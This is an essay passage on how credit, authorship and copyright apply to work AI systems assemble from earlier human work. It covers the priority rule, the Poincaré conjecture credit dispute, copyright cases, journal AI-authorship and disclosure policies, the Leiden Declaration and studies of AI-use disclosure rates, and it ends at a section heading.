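# Credit and authorship for work that AI systems assemble from earlier human work

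## How credit is divided when someone combines earlier ideas

Credit for intellectual work is the recognition, and sometimes the money, that people receive for a theorem, a paper, a text or a picture. By custom, scholars credit the discoverer with the result and cite the people whose ideas the discoverer used. Copyright instead depends on who composed the particular words or images. Scholarly custom and copyright law both developed around people who read others' work and then made something of their own, and AI systems now do a good deal of that reading and making.

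Suppose a mathematician gives an open problem to a language model, and the model returns a proof that combines a lemma from one published paper with a technique from another. Nobody had combined the two before. People disagree about whose theorem it is. Some credit the mathematician who asked the question, some credit the company that built the model, and some credit the two people who supplied the ideas, who may never hear about the proof. Others hold that the theorem has no author.

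A language model is a program that produces text piece by piece, using patterns it has extracted from a very large body of writing called its training data. A prompt is the text a user gives the model, and the output is what the model returns. In mathematics, the output may be a proof written for Lean, software that checks a formal proof step by step, so a reader can know the proof is right without knowing where its ideas came from. A source is an earlier human work whose ideas or wording went into a new one, and a predecessor is the person who made the source. Recombination means making something new by joining ideas or material that existed separately.

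### Three things that people call credit

The question "whose theorem is it?" runs together discovery credit, authorship and ownership.

Discovery credit is recognition for finding a result, and by custom it goes to whoever made the result public first. Authorship means being named as the maker of a work. In scholarship, authors are also responsible for errors, so if a proof has a gap, the author has to fix it or withdraw the paper. Ownership is a legal right to stop other people from copying the work, or to charge them for it.

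These come apart all the time. The writer of a school textbook is the author of its chapter on Pythagoras and gets no discovery credit for the theorem. An employee may write a manual as part of her job, and under US law her employer owns the copyright. Nobody owns Pythagoras's theorem. So the mathematician with the language model could have a good claim under one heading and a hopeless one under another. (A machine brings complications of its own, since most journals refuse to list an AI system as an author and US copyright covers only what a human being created.)

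### The priority rule and the duty to cite

The priority rule is the custom of crediting a discovery to whoever publishes it first. The sociologist Robert Merton gave it its classic treatment in 1957. Scientists have fought for centuries over who was first. Newton, for example, quarrelled with Leibniz over the calculus and with Hooke over optics and gravitation. Merton argued that people in these fights were responding to a broken rule rather than acting out of vanity, since modest people joined in, as did bystanders with nothing to gain. In his account, scientists give their results away by publishing them, because anyone may then use them. The only property the discoverer keeps is other people's recognition of having found the result, so taking that recognition is a kind of theft.

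The priority rule gives very little credit to a team that reaches the same result a month later, even if it worked longer and owed nothing to the winner. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, explained this harshness as a way of spreading researchers over competing programmes to maximise the benefit to society. The philosopher Philip Kitcher had begun this line of thought in 1990. An example with invented numbers shows how the rule spreads researchers. Ten mathematicians want to solve a problem. Approach A has a 60% chance of working and approach B a 30% chance, and they cannot both work. Everyone on the right approach is equally likely to finish first. If all ten choose A, each has a 6% chance of the credit, while anyone who moves alone to B has a 30% chance. Some therefore move, until seven are on A and three on B. If everyone on the successful approach received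 full credit instead, all ten would stay on A.

Strevens adds that one reason to credit only the winner is that a second success usually brings society little that the first did not. The argument as a whole is that crediting only the winner gets problems solved, not that the winner deserves the credit. It depends on researchers wanting credit enough to change what they work on.

The priority rule would work badly without a second custom, the duty to cite. Anyone who uses another person's idea has to cite the source, which gives that person credit. A writer who omits the citation, and so presents someone else's words or ideas as her own, commits plagiarism, which breaches academic norms but may not break any law. People eventually stop citing an idea when it becomes common knowledge. Physicists who differentiate a function, for example, do not cite Newton. Merton called this obliteration by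 incorporation.

Citation credits published work. Someone who helps with the paper itself, say by suggesting an approach or catching an error, is normally thanked in the acknowledgements. For authorship, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose criteria many scientific journals follow, asks for a substantial contribution to the work, a share in writing or revising it, approval of the final version, and willingness to answer for it. Anyone who meets only some of these criteria goes in the acknowledgements. Mathematicians tend to settle the matter among themselves. The geometer Richard Hamilton recalled telling his colleague Shing-Tung Yau that he ought to add Yau's name to a paper because they had worked on its problem together for years, but Yau declined.

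Fame also affects who gets credit, and it put obscure predecessors at a disadvantage long before AI systems existed. In 1968 Merton wrote that when a famous scientist and an unknown one publish a paper together, or make the same discovery independently, readers give most of the credit to the famous one. He drew on Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates and named the pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have. Merton later conceded that he had relied so heavily on Zuckerman's interviews that she should have been his co-author.

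### A worked case: the Poincaré conjecture

In 1904 the French mathematician Henri Poincaré asked how someone living inside a finite three-dimensional shape without edges could tell that it was a three-sphere, the three-dimensional analogue of a ball's surface. His test was whether every loop could be shrunk to a point without leaving the shape. If so, the shape should be a three-sphere, however distorted. (The surface of a doughnut fails the test because a loop around the hole can't be shrunk to a point.) For almost a century nobody could prove that passing the test was enough.

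Hamilton, then at Cornell, opened the route that worked. In 1982 he introduced an equation, the Ricci flow:

$$\frac{\partial g_{ij}}{\partial t} = -2R_{ij}$$

Here $g_{ij}$ is the metric, the rule for measuring distances inside the shape, and $R_{ij}$ is the Ricci curvature, which measures how the shape bends. The flow shrinks distances in directions where this curvature is positive and stretches them where it is negative, so the curvature tends to even out, much as heat does in a metal bar. Hamilton proved that a shape with positive Ricci curvature everywhere grows steadily rounder, and that it must be a three-sphere if it also passes Poincaré's test.

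Other shapes may have a part that pinches down to nothing in a finite time. The equation breaks down at such a point, which is called a singularity. *Hamilton-Perelman's Proof of the Poincaré Conjecture and the Geometrization Conjecture* (Cao and Zhu, 2006) sets out the programme Hamilton built to deal with this. One runs the flow until a singularity forms, cuts out the bad region, caps the ends, and restarts the flow, repeating this as necessary. One can work out what the original shape was if every finite stretch of time contains only finitely many of these surgeries and one understands how the flow behaves in the long run.

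Hamilton had predecessors too. The Clay Mathematics Institute (2010), a private foundation that had offered a million-dollar prize for the problem, traced his equation to Joseph Fourier's 1822 work on heat and a 1963 paper by James Eells and Joseph Sampson. It also noted that physicists had arrived at the same equation independently. According to Hamilton, Yau pointed out to him in the early 1980s that the pinching might split a shape into its simpler parts, and that this could lead to a proof of the conjecture.

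Then progress stopped. Hamilton could not rule out one kind of singularity, the "cigar", which surgery cannot remove. And no one could rule out that the surgeries would come closer and closer together in time until the procedure could not continue.

Grigori Perelman, a mathematician in St Petersburg, got past both obstacles in three papers that he posted online in 2002 and 2003. He introduced a quantity, which he named entropy, that only increases as the flow runs, and used it to prove that the shape cannot collapse locally in the way a cigar would require. To understand the singularities he brought in work by Jeff Cheeger and A. D. Aleksandrov on the limits of changing spaces, a subject that, according to the Clay Mathematics Institute, had not seemed to have anything to do with the conjecture. He found a way of cutting finely enough that the surgeries stay apart. His third paper added a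 shortcut for the Poincaré case: a shape that passes the loop test vanishes altogether in finite time, so nobody has to follow the flow for ever. (Tobias Colding and William Minicozzi gave a proof of that step as well.)

Perelman acknowledged the earlier work he built on. "In this paper we carry out some details of Hamilton program," he wrote in the first of his three papers. He also noted that one of his new tools was closely related to one in earlier work by Peter Li and Yau.

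The trouble came from the people who wrote up the proof. Perelman's papers were terse, and several teams began filling in the details. Bruce Kleiner and John Lott posted notes on the first paper in June 2003. Three years later, Huai-Dong Cao and Xi-Ping Zhu published more than 300 pages in the *Asian Journal of Mathematics* under the title "A Complete Proof of the Poincaré and Geometrization Conjectures". The geometrization conjecture, William Thurston's, is broader and includes Poincaré's. *Structures of Three-Manifolds* (2006) credited Cao and Zhu with the first complete and detailed account of the proof. Some readers thought they were claiming more than that with their title. *The New Yorker* covered the dispute, and its portrayal of Yau as seeking undeserved credit led to a threat of legal action, Hond (2006) reported in *Holes in the Argument*.

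Kleiner and Lott had a narrower complaint. They rightly objected that the paper used an argument of theirs without naming them. In *Erratum to "A Complete Proof of the Poincaré and Geometrization Conjectures"*, Cao and Zhu said they had looked at the Kleiner–Lott notes sometime between June 2003 and early 2004 and had included the argument in their own notes. When they wrote the paper from their own notes more than a year later, they overlooked where the argument came from. Worse, their introduction had presented this passage as one of the places where their proof differed from Perelman's.

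Cao and Zhu also changed the paper's title and abstract to reflect their view that "the full credit" for proving the conjecture belongs to Hamilton and Perelman. The erratum had restored an attribution, and the new title removed any appearance that they were claiming credit for the discovery. They remained the paper's authors, since they had written it and were still responsible for it, and they continued to claim particular steps as their own, including part of the proof that Hamilton's methods still apply after surgery.

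In March 2010 the Clay Institute awarded its prize to Perelman alone. In the announcement, however, it called Hamilton "the driving force" in developing the theory of Ricci flow in mathematics and described his results at some length before Perelman's.

Perelman turned the money down. He gave the institute no reason, but according to CBS News' *Math Guru Perelman*, he told the Russian news agency Interfax that he considered his contribution no greater than Hamilton's and that he disagreed with the "organized mathematical community", whose decisions he thought unjust. The Moscow Times' *Perelman Rejects $1M Prize* gave the same reason, but it went too far in describing Hamilton as "ignored by the institute". The institute had praised Hamilton in the announcement and had given him its research award in 2003 for the Ricci flow, though it declined to count him among the solvers.

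So the custom did reward the originator, though for his method rather than the theorem. Hamilton got citations, a programme that bears his name, the American Mathematical Society's Steele Prize in 2009 for the 1982 paper, and half of the million-dollar Shaw Prize in 2011. Perelman got credit for the theorem and was offered a Fields Medal and a Millennium Prize, but declined both. Whether that split was fair depends on how one weighs two decades of building a method against the ideas that made it work. Perelman, who knew both parts better than almost anyone, thought the finisher had no better claim. His complaint also bears on the incentive argument for the priority rule. If only the finisher is rewarded, nobody has much reason to start a programme that may take twenty years and need someone else's ideas to finish. Prizes for methods, like the Steele, partly make up for this.

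### How much of good science is recombination

Perelman's proof combined a familiar body of work with a subject that few people had connected with it. There is some evidence that this mixture is characteristic of influential science in general. In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact*, Uzzi and colleagues (2013) examined which earlier works were cited together in each of 17.9 million papers from the Web of Science, a citation database.

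They matched each pair of cited works to the journals that published them, then compared how often each pair of journals appeared with how often it would appear by chance. To estimate the chance rate, they repeatedly shuffled the citation links between papers, keeping the number of citations each paper gave and received the same. They called a pair conventional if it appeared more often than in the shuffled data, and novel if it appeared less often. In 1980, for instance, the chemistry journal *Tetrahedron* was paired with *Experientia* far more often than expected by chance, and with *Life Sciences* far less often.

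Each paper then got two scores. The median of its pairs showed how conventional most of its sources were, and the tenth percentile showed whether it also had some unusual pairings. A "hit" was a paper in the top 5% by citations over the eight years after publication, so 5 in 100 papers overall were hits.

| Main body of references | Some unusual pairings? | Hits per 100 papers |
|---|---|---|
| Highly conventional | Yes | 9.11 |
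| Highly conventional | No | 5.82 |
| Less conventional | Yes | 5.33 |
| Less conventional | No | 2.05 |

The pattern held across decades and most of science. Teams also made the unusual pairings more often than people working alone. About half of papers with three or more authors had them, compared with 36% of single-author papers.

A careful reader might reasonably caution against concluding more from these numbers than they support.

 

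The measure uses journals as a crude stand-in for ideas. It counts every paper with a bibliography as some kind of combination, so the data can show which combinations other scientists cite, but not that all discovery is recombination. Citations also reflect fame as well as merit. Still, the most-cited papers rely heavily on combinations already familiar in their fields, and scientists have never treated that as a reason to withhold credit from the person who combined the ideas.

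### What copyright protects

Copyright has no priority rule and no general duty to cite. It protects expression (the particular form someone gives to ideas) and leaves the ideas, facts and methods free for anyone to use.

The leading American case on this is *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Charles Selden had published a book explaining a new system of bookkeeping, with ruled forms for using it. Baker then sold account books that used a similar system, with the columns and headings arranged differently. The Supreme Court held that Selden's copyright covered his explanation but not the system itself, and that he needed a patent for a monopoly on the method. Congress later wrote the principle into the Copyright Act, which excludes ideas, methods and discoveries from protection however an author describes them.

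A theorem falls on the free side of that line, and so does the reasoning of a proof. Anyone could write out Perelman's argument in new words without asking him, and several teams did. What Cao and Zhu owed Kleiner and Lott for their argument was an academic debt. (Copying the wording of the notes would be another matter.)

Copyright protects only original works, but the legal standard for originality is low. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a publisher, Feist, had copied listings from a small telephone company's white pages into a larger regional directory. Four fictitious entries that the telephone company had planted to catch copiers proved the copying. The Supreme Court still ruled for Feist. It held that originality requires independent creation and at least a little creativity, that listing names alphabetically shows none, and that the effort of gathering the listings does not count.

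*Feist* is also the main authority on compilations, which are the closest thing in copyright law to recombination. Someone who collects existing material can own a copyright in its selection and arrangement if those choices are creative enough. That copyright is "thin", meaning it does not cover the facts or other people's writing in the collection, so a rival may take the facts and arrange them differently.

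Copyright does not depend on being first either. The Court gave the example of two poets who, without knowing of each other, compose identical poems. Both poems are original and both poets get a copyright, whereas under the priority rule the second poet would have got nothing.

Predecessors have a much stronger position when a new work takes their expression. The copyright owner of the original has the right to make or license derivative works, which are works based on it, such as a translation, an abridgement or a film of a novel. A translator who has permission owns only what she added. A translator who has neither permission nor an exception such as fair use infringes the copyright and gets no protection for the parts that use the original unlawfully. She infringes even if she names the novelist on the title page, whereas borrowing an idea without citing its source does not infringe copyright.

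Patent law directly tests whether a combination was obvious. *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007) concerned a car pedal that joined an adjustable pedal assembly to an electronic sensor, both of which already existed. A lower court had looked for a specific teaching, suggestion or motivation that would have led an engineer to combine them. The Supreme Court found that approach too rigid and held that joining familiar elements by known methods is likely to be obvious when the result is predictable. It judged obviousness from the standpoint of a person of ordinary skill in the field, whom it described as "a person of ordinary creativity, not an automaton", and found the pedal obvious. Neither academic custom nor copyright has a comparable test. Whoever first publishes an easy theorem still gets credit for it, though colleagues may not think much of it.

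| | Academic custom | US copyright |
|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | A citation, until the idea becomes common knowledge; sometimes a separate prize for the method | Nothing for ideas, facts or methods; control over copying and adapting the original expression |
| Combiner | Discovery credit, if first to publish; authorship, with the duty to answer for errors | Copyright in new wording and in creative selection or arrangement; no rights in the theorem or in borrowed material |

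## The view that the people who use the system are the authors

Almost all research publishers treat a language model as a tool and the person who uses it as the resulting paper's author. On this view, a mathematician who asks a model for a proof signs the paper, gets the credit, and has to answer for it if it is wrong.

On this view, nobody can take credit as an author without accepting responsibility for the work. A model cannot accept responsibility, so the people who use it are the authors, and they take on all of an author's duties, including finding and citing the earlier work that the model drew on. If a mathematician uses a model to produce a proof, and the proof uses somebody's lemma without citing it, she is responsible for the missing citation even if she had never heard of the lemma.

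Responsibility here means bearing the consequences of a fault. A model can often repair a faulty proof faster than its user can, but retraction and exclusion only work on someone with a reputation or a career to lose. In May 2026, arXiv, an online archive where researchers post papers before peer review, clarified its penalty for careless use of AI. Authors get a one-year ban if a submission contains "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check what a model gave them. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs the archive's computer science section, said in the announcement that readers can't trust anything in a paper whose authors skipped that check (quoted in FlowingData, 2026).

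### What the rules require

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE) lists accountability for the work as one of its four criteria for authorship. In *Use of AI by Authors*, it excludes chatbots from authorship because they cannot be responsible for a work's accuracy, integrity and originality.

The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals on misconduct, had reached the same conclusion on 13 February 2023, within three months of ChatGPT's release. COPE (2023) also gave legal reasons. A model is not a legal entity, so it can't declare whether it has a conflict of interest, and it can't manage copyright and licence agreements.

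The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society for computer scientists that publishes many of the field's journals and conference papers, makes being human a separate requirement for authorship. ACM (2023) required every author to be "an identifiable human being", to have made substantial intellectual contributions, and to take full responsibility for everything in the published work. A later wording, which the mathematician Michael Harris quotes in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, also requires the contributions to be "demonstrable". ACM doesn't allow collective authorship, so a company can't be listed as the author in place of its staff.

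The difference in reasoning would matter if the law ever gave AI systems some kind of standing, because COPE would lose part of its argument while ACM would still want a human. At present the rules agree. *Endorsement of artificial intelligence guidelines across leading endocrinology journals* covered 100 journals, and 84 had guidelines that mentioned AI. Of those, 78 barred AI authors, six did not state a position, and none allowed them.

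The duty to cite was written down later. COPE made authors liable for any breach of publication ethics in the parts a model produced, which would include plagiarism, but did not mention the model's sources. ICMJE (2026) announced a new Section V on AI in January 2026 that states the duty explicitly. In that section, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing*, the committee warns that AI tools may incorporate other people's material without proper attribution, so "humans are responsible for citing appropriate sources", getting permission where necessary and making sure there is no plagiarism. Naming the model is not enough because the committee does not accept AI-generated material as a primary source.

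This asks more of a user than it may seem to, because someone who gets an argument from a model has no notes showing where it came from. When Cao and Zhu left out a citation to Kleiner and Lott, they could at least trace the omission through their own notes.

The rules differ most over disclosure. ACM used to require authors to disclose any content a model had generated. *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, from the computing education conference SIGCSE TS, quotes ACM's updated policy. Authors must now describe in detail any AI they used in the research itself, but they need not mention help with the writing.

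In January 2023, H. Holden Thorp, the editor-in-chief of *Science*, wrote that authors could not use text from ChatGPT or any other AI tool. The journal now allows it if authors declare any drafting in the acknowledgements, according to *Science (AAAS) AI Policy*, a guide from Manusights, a company that sells manuscript checks. Springer Nature, which publishes *Nature*, exempted copy editing with AI from disclosure in an earlier version of its rules, *Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. Its current *AI Guidance for Researchers, Editors and Reviewers* tells authors to declare that too.

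Research and Innovation Portsmouth's *ChatGPT continues to make headlines* (2023) reported that under arXiv's 2023 rules, authors had to report significant use of AI by the standards of their own field. The JAMA Network, which publishes the *Journal of the American Medical Association* and its sister journals, revised its rules in August 2026. RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026) summarised the revised rules.

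| Rules | AI used in the research | AI that drafts text | AI that tidies the language |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICMJE | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose |
| ACM | Describe in the methods section | No disclosure | No disclosure |
| *Science* journals | Describe in the methods section | Declare in the acknowledgements | No disclosure |
| Springer Nature | Describe in the methods section and add an AI Use Declaration | AI Use Declaration | AI Use Declaration |
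| JAMA Network | Describe in the methods section | Acknowledge; not allowed for opinion pieces or letters | No disclosure for grammar and spelling |
| arXiv (2023) | Report significant use | Report significant use | Report only if significant |

So a researcher who has a model polish her English has to declare it at *Nature*, but not at an ACM conference or at *Science*. If she guesses wrong, her paper could be retracted. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* reports that COPE's revised guidelines list undisclosed involvement of AI as a form of misrepresentation that justifies retraction. The publishers' association STM is working with COPE and two international science bodies on a common standard, according to its *Global reporting standard for AI disclosure in research*.

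### The Leiden Declaration

Mathematicians have spelled out the position in more detail than the journals have. In September 2025, around 60 people, including mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers and historians, met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden to discuss the mechanisation of mathematical research. A working group of 16 spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) and published it on 2 June 2026. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it, as has the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the main library of mathematics written for Lean. More than 4,400 people have signed it.

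The group thinks mathematicians share certain values, one of which is that results belong to specific authors, who take credit for the discovery and responsibility for its correctness. In the group's view, AI threatens this value because models trained on published mathematics frequently fail to cite the human work they synthesise. Announcing results in press releases and blog posts makes the problem worse, since companies tend to emphasise the tool and play down the earlier work that made it possible.

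Its recommendations to individual mathematicians follow from that. Responsibility for a paper's correctness, and for complete and accurate citations to earlier work, "remains exclusively with the human authors". The ICMJE requires much the same. The next clause, which has caused more argument, states that credit and responsibility continue to belong to humans in the mathematical community, and that mathematicians should not give either to an automated system.

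That clause does not specify which humans get the credit. The next sentence refers to "the collective human labor behind a result", which includes the work of predecessors as well as the user's. A mathematician could sign the Declaration and still think that the person who typed the prompt deserves little credit.

The clause on attribution requires mathematicians who use automated tools to make a "proactive effort to find and credit the sources that made a new result possible", because the tools are known to be bad at attributing ideas. The group adds an instruction that the journals' rules lack: "Where a satisfactory attribution is not possible, state this explicitly in the publication."

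The mathematician whose proof joins a lemma to a technique can search for the lemma and cite the paper where it first appeared. She doesn't need to know whether the model took it from that paper or from a later textbook, since she owes the citation to whoever had the idea. The technique may be harder to attribute. Perhaps three papers use something like it under different names, and she can't tell whether any of them contributed to the proof. She can cite all three as related work, but under the Declaration she should also say that she couldn't attribute the technique properly.

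The ICMJE expects authors to be able to assert that their paper contains no plagiarism, including in text that a model produced. Asserting this about the technique would be risky. The Leiden instruction is more realistic, but admitting failure takes little effort, and the predecessor gets nothing from the admission unless somebody reads it, recognises the technique and writes in. The group also gives no guidance on how long an author must look before she may give up.

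### Blame without credit

Sebastian Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI Entails a Credit–Blame Asymmetry*, described a problem for anyone who wants to keep credit and responsibility together. People can deserve blame for carelessness, which takes no skill or effort, but credit for an achievement usually requires some of both. So a user who publishes whatever a model returns may deserve full blame if it is wrong but very little credit if it is brilliant.

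Suppose two mathematicians type the same one-line request into an AI system. One gets a correct proof, the other gets a proof with a gap, and both post the result without reading it. The one who posted the flawed proof was careless and deserves the blame she gets. The other did the same thing and had better luck, so it's hard to see how she earned credit for the theorem.

Ordinary people also seem to treat credit and blame differently. Brian Earp, Porsdam Mann and others later ran an experiment with about 1,800 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants generally gave a user more credit for a beneficial text when the model had learned from the user's own earlier writing. When the text was harmful, the kind of model mostly made no significant difference to how much they blamed the user.

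The asymmetry also creates a problem for the authorship rules. Both the ICMJE and ACM require a substantial contribution as well as responsibility. Someone who types one line and takes full responsibility for the result meets the responsibility requirement but arguably has not made a substantial contribution. If she has not, the paper has no qualified author, although the rules were written on the assumption that some human will always qualify.

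An editor could still credit the user as an author by counting the question and the checking as a substantial contribution. Choosing a good problem takes skill, and checking a hard proof can take months. But colleagues who suggest problems usually get an acknowledgement rather than authorship, and referees check proofs without becoming authors.

Springer Nature comes closer than most to addressing the difficulty. It sorts uses of AI into green, amber and red, and forbids the red ones, which include AI that has "replaced accountable human contribution". It also forbids authors to present a model's hypotheses or conclusions as human work. A mathematician whose proof was made entirely by a model can obey the second rule by disclosing this, but she would still seem to break the first, so disclosure alone may not get the paper published.

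Software such as Lean weakens the argument from responsibility in another way. If Lean has accepted a proof, the proof has no gap for anyone to answer for. Somebody still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims it means, and the Leiden group warns that the difficulty lies in translating between formal and human versions of a concept. Somebody also has to find the sources. A competent person could do both jobs without having contributed to the discovery. The need for this work is a good reason to require a human name on the paper, but a weaker reason to credit that person with the theorem.

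### The student who relayed ChatGPT's answers

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow posed the problem as a thought experiment in Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026). Suppose you are writing a paper with a student by email. You both put in equal effort, so you will both be authors. Then you discover that the student was mostly feeding your emails to ChatGPT and sending you the replies. Fortnow thinks the student should come off the paper, but that it would feel strange to write it up with you as the sole author.

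Under the rules, the student fairly clearly doesn't qualify as an author. He contributed few ideas of his own, may not be able to defend the ones he sent, and misled his co-author. You meet every criterion, because you supplied half the thinking and read the other half closely enough to build on it. You would therefore sign alone and disclose what ChatGPT did.

That probably feels strange because your share of the work hasn't changed. You did half of it when the student's name was on the paper and half of it now, but a single name suggests that you did it all. The disclosure corrects this for anyone who reads as far as the methods section, but not for a hiring committee that counts single-author papers.

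The student's secrecy makes the case look simpler than it is. Suppose he had told you at the start that he would put your questions to ChatGPT. You would probably have replied that you could do that yourself, and his claim to be an author would have been no better. But the mathematician with the open problem does much the same thing when she passes on a question and passes back the answer. It isn't obvious why relaying should make her an author if it doesn't make him one.

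Fortnow doesn't go that far. He considers a model a tool once its maker has released it. He thinks a researcher who uses it to answer an open question, even with a single prompt, should disclose the model's role but needn't add the maker as a co-author. He wouldn't list the mathematicians whose work was in the training data either, since scholars cite the people they rely on and don't make them authors. If somebody built an AI mathematician that read papers and wrote its own without any prompts, he would name the builder as author.

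One way to reconcile these answers is to give authorship to the available person best placed to answer for the paper, whether or not that person earned it in the ordinary sense. The email paper already has someone well placed to answer for it, whereas the mathematician is the only person available to answer for hers.

### Authorship as a decision about accountability

Harris, who teaches at Columbia and belonged to the Leiden working group, is comfortable treating authorship as a decision. Several mathematicians had told him they would not sign the Declaration because they thought an AI system that generated a valid proof should, in some circumstances, count as its author. He answered in Silicon Reckoner that the clause on human authorship is a political statement. He said it was not deduced from a universal concept of the author, so showing that it doesn't fit such a concept would not refute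 it.

A comment that follows the post supplies a reason for making the choice this way. Decisions about authorship reflect how people want to organise themselves, the commenter argued, and holding someone to account is only meaningful if it can make a difference to them. At present it makes no difference to a piece of software. Whoever takes the blame for a publication's bad points should therefore get the credit for its good ones. (OpenAI has divided the two, taking responsibility for its system's proofs while calling a claim of human authorship a misrepresentation.)

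On this account, the credit–blame asymmetry is irrelevant because the byline never measured effort. Science already assigns credit partly without regard to effort, under the priority rule. A community can decide that it needs a person to hold responsible for every paper, and that offering a byline with some prestige is a sensible way to recruit one.

Another commenter accepted all this but argued that a human could still list the AI as a co-author and answer for its share, since every human author already has to take responsibility for the whole of an ACM paper. The need for accountability rules this out only if everyone on the byline must be accountable, as ACM's criteria require.

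More seriously, this defence makes bylines less informative. If an author is just the person who will answer for the paper, her name no longer shows who had the ideas. Universities hire and promote people on the assumption that it does.

Editors also seem to want more than accountability. Under the August 2026 rules, JAMA's editors no longer accept opinion pieces or letters drafted with AI, even if the author promises to answer for every word. According to RheumNow, the editors want human insight in these pieces. The machine-learning conference NeurIPS made a similar rule for position papers, according to *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* (2026), a commentary that objects to such restrictions.

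That commentary is itself a good example of authorship as accountability. Its writer, who will co-chair an ACM conference in 2027, discloses at the end that an AI wrote most of it from a detailed prompt and a collection of papers. The whole process took about an hour. The writer takes full responsibility for the content and stands by every opinion in it. ACM's rules for writing would not have required the disclosure.

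Accountability also depends on authors having time to check what they sign. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) reported that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, up from 20,569 two years earlier, and that AI tools were contributing to the increase. There used to be a practical limit on how many papers one person could produce. Since 1 October, arXiv has restricted how fast anyone can submit, as a stopgap while its staff decide what to expect of authors who use these tools. An author who signs a paper a week may be willing to answer for all of them, but is unlikely to have traced the sources of each.

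### How often authors disclose

If readers can't learn from the byline who did the thinking, they have to learn it from a disclosure, which authors seldom provide. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues examined 82,829 manuscripts submitted to 13 JAMA Network journals between September 2023 and May 2025. These journals ask every author about AI at submission, so the researchers could count answers for rejected papers as well as published ones. Authors declared some AI use for 2,257 manuscripts, or 2.7%.

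A later version of the study ran to October 2025 and covered more than 105,000 manuscripts. *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (Awesome Capital, 2026) reports that the overall disclosure rate was higher in this version, at 3.3%, and that the rate climbed from 1.7% at the start of the period to 6.0% at the end. About two-thirds of the declared uses were correcting or refining language, and only 5.5% were drafting.

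In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues did a similar count at 49 BMJ Group journals, which made disclosure compulsory in April 2024. Authors disclosed AI use in 1,431 (5.7%) of the 25,114 research papers submitted between then and November. Of those authors, 87% had used it to improve their writing and 6.1% to generate data or other output.

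Neither study measured how much AI the authors used. AlFayyad and colleagues compared their figure with surveys in which between 50% and 76% of researchers reported using AI, and concluded that authors may be underreporting. That is very likely right, but the comparison exaggerates the gap, because a researcher who uses a chatbot to summarise other people's papers would say yes to the survey and might still have nothing to declare about a particular manuscript. Both studies also cover only medical journals, and their data stop in 2024 and 2025, when the tools were much weaker.

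Disclosure rates in published papers are lower still. In a 2026 *PNAS* study, He and Bu looked for disclosures in more than 75,000 papers published since 2023. They found 76, or about 0.1%, even though 70% of journals had clear rules, according to Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026). Of the papers they suspected of using AI writing tools, about one in 40 included a disclosure, though this figure is less certain than the count because the suspicions weren't proven. *The Presence and Nature of AI-Use Disclosure Statements in Medical Education Journals* found statements in 51 of 2,046 empirical articles, or 2.5%. Part of the difference may be that the JAMA and BMJ journals ask every author directly.

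Authors have some reason not to disclose that they used AI. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, pointed out that journals don't explain how they treat a disclosure, so an author may fear that a well-written manuscript will score lower if she admits she had help. In the JAMA data, disclosure was more common among manuscripts that editors rejected, or authors withdrew, before review than among those that editors accepted or sent back for revision. That doesn't show that editors penalize disclosure, since weaker papers may involve more AI, but it is unlikely to reassure authors. Matsubara also noted that authors often can't tell where correcting grammar ends and editing begins.

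People draw opposite lessons from this. In *AI policies fail to reduce undisclosed AI use*, Bradford quotes Glynn, a critic of the *PNAS* study, who wants publishers to stop exempting "light editing" because nobody knows where it ends. *ACM's New AI Policy Is Almost Right* proposes dropping special AI disclosures and having authors archive a detailed log of the research, including the prompts and the papers the system retrieved. Such a log would give readers far more information than a sentence in the acknowledgements, but it would not record what the model absorbed in training, which may well be the source of an uncited lemma.

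Low rates of disclosure harm attribution more than accountability. Authors are answerable for a false result whether or not they disclose using a model, and other researchers can find the error by reading the paper. A missing source is harder to spot. A referee who doesn't know that a model supplied the key step will probably assume that the author thought of it, and so has less reason to look for the person who thought of it first.

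## The view that the AI system or its maker should be named

The simplest argument for naming the AI system, or the company that built it, is that readers could then learn from the byline who or what did the work, without relying on a disclosure. A mathematician who signs a proof she did not devise gives readers false information about its origin, even if she is willing to take responsibility for it.

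OpenAI took this position in August 2026, when it published ten results on open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. An internal version of Astra, a model it was preparing to release, had found the arguments, using text generation that would have cost a customer about $2,000. Staff worked with the same model to turn the arguments into manuscripts, and the model then wrote a version of each in Lean. In *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the company argued that claiming human authorship for a proof made entirely by an AI system "would misrepresent both the system's contribution" and real human intellectual work. It took responsibility for the proofs' correctness but said that the arguments came from the system.

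This separates credit from responsibility, though the journals' rules try to keep them together. The two can reasonably be separated. The head of a hospital is responsible for operations she didn't perform, but she would be lying if she said she had performed them. The credit–blame asymmetry also favours OpenAI here.

Timothy Gowers, a mathematician who attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign the Declaration, agrees with at least part of this view. In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration*, he wrote that nobody had credited a human with OpenAI's solution to the unit distance problem, a question of Paul Erdős's about points in the plane, and that nobody should. Michael Harris reported in Silicon Reckoner's *Mathematics is not rational, really!* that Gowers and another mathematician, Thomas Hales, both regard an AI as the result's legitimate author. Gowers doesn't say this in his own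 post, and someone can think no human deserves the credit without wanting to name a model as the author.

People who do want something other than a human name there could put the model alone, the model alongside human co-authors, or the company.

### The model as the author

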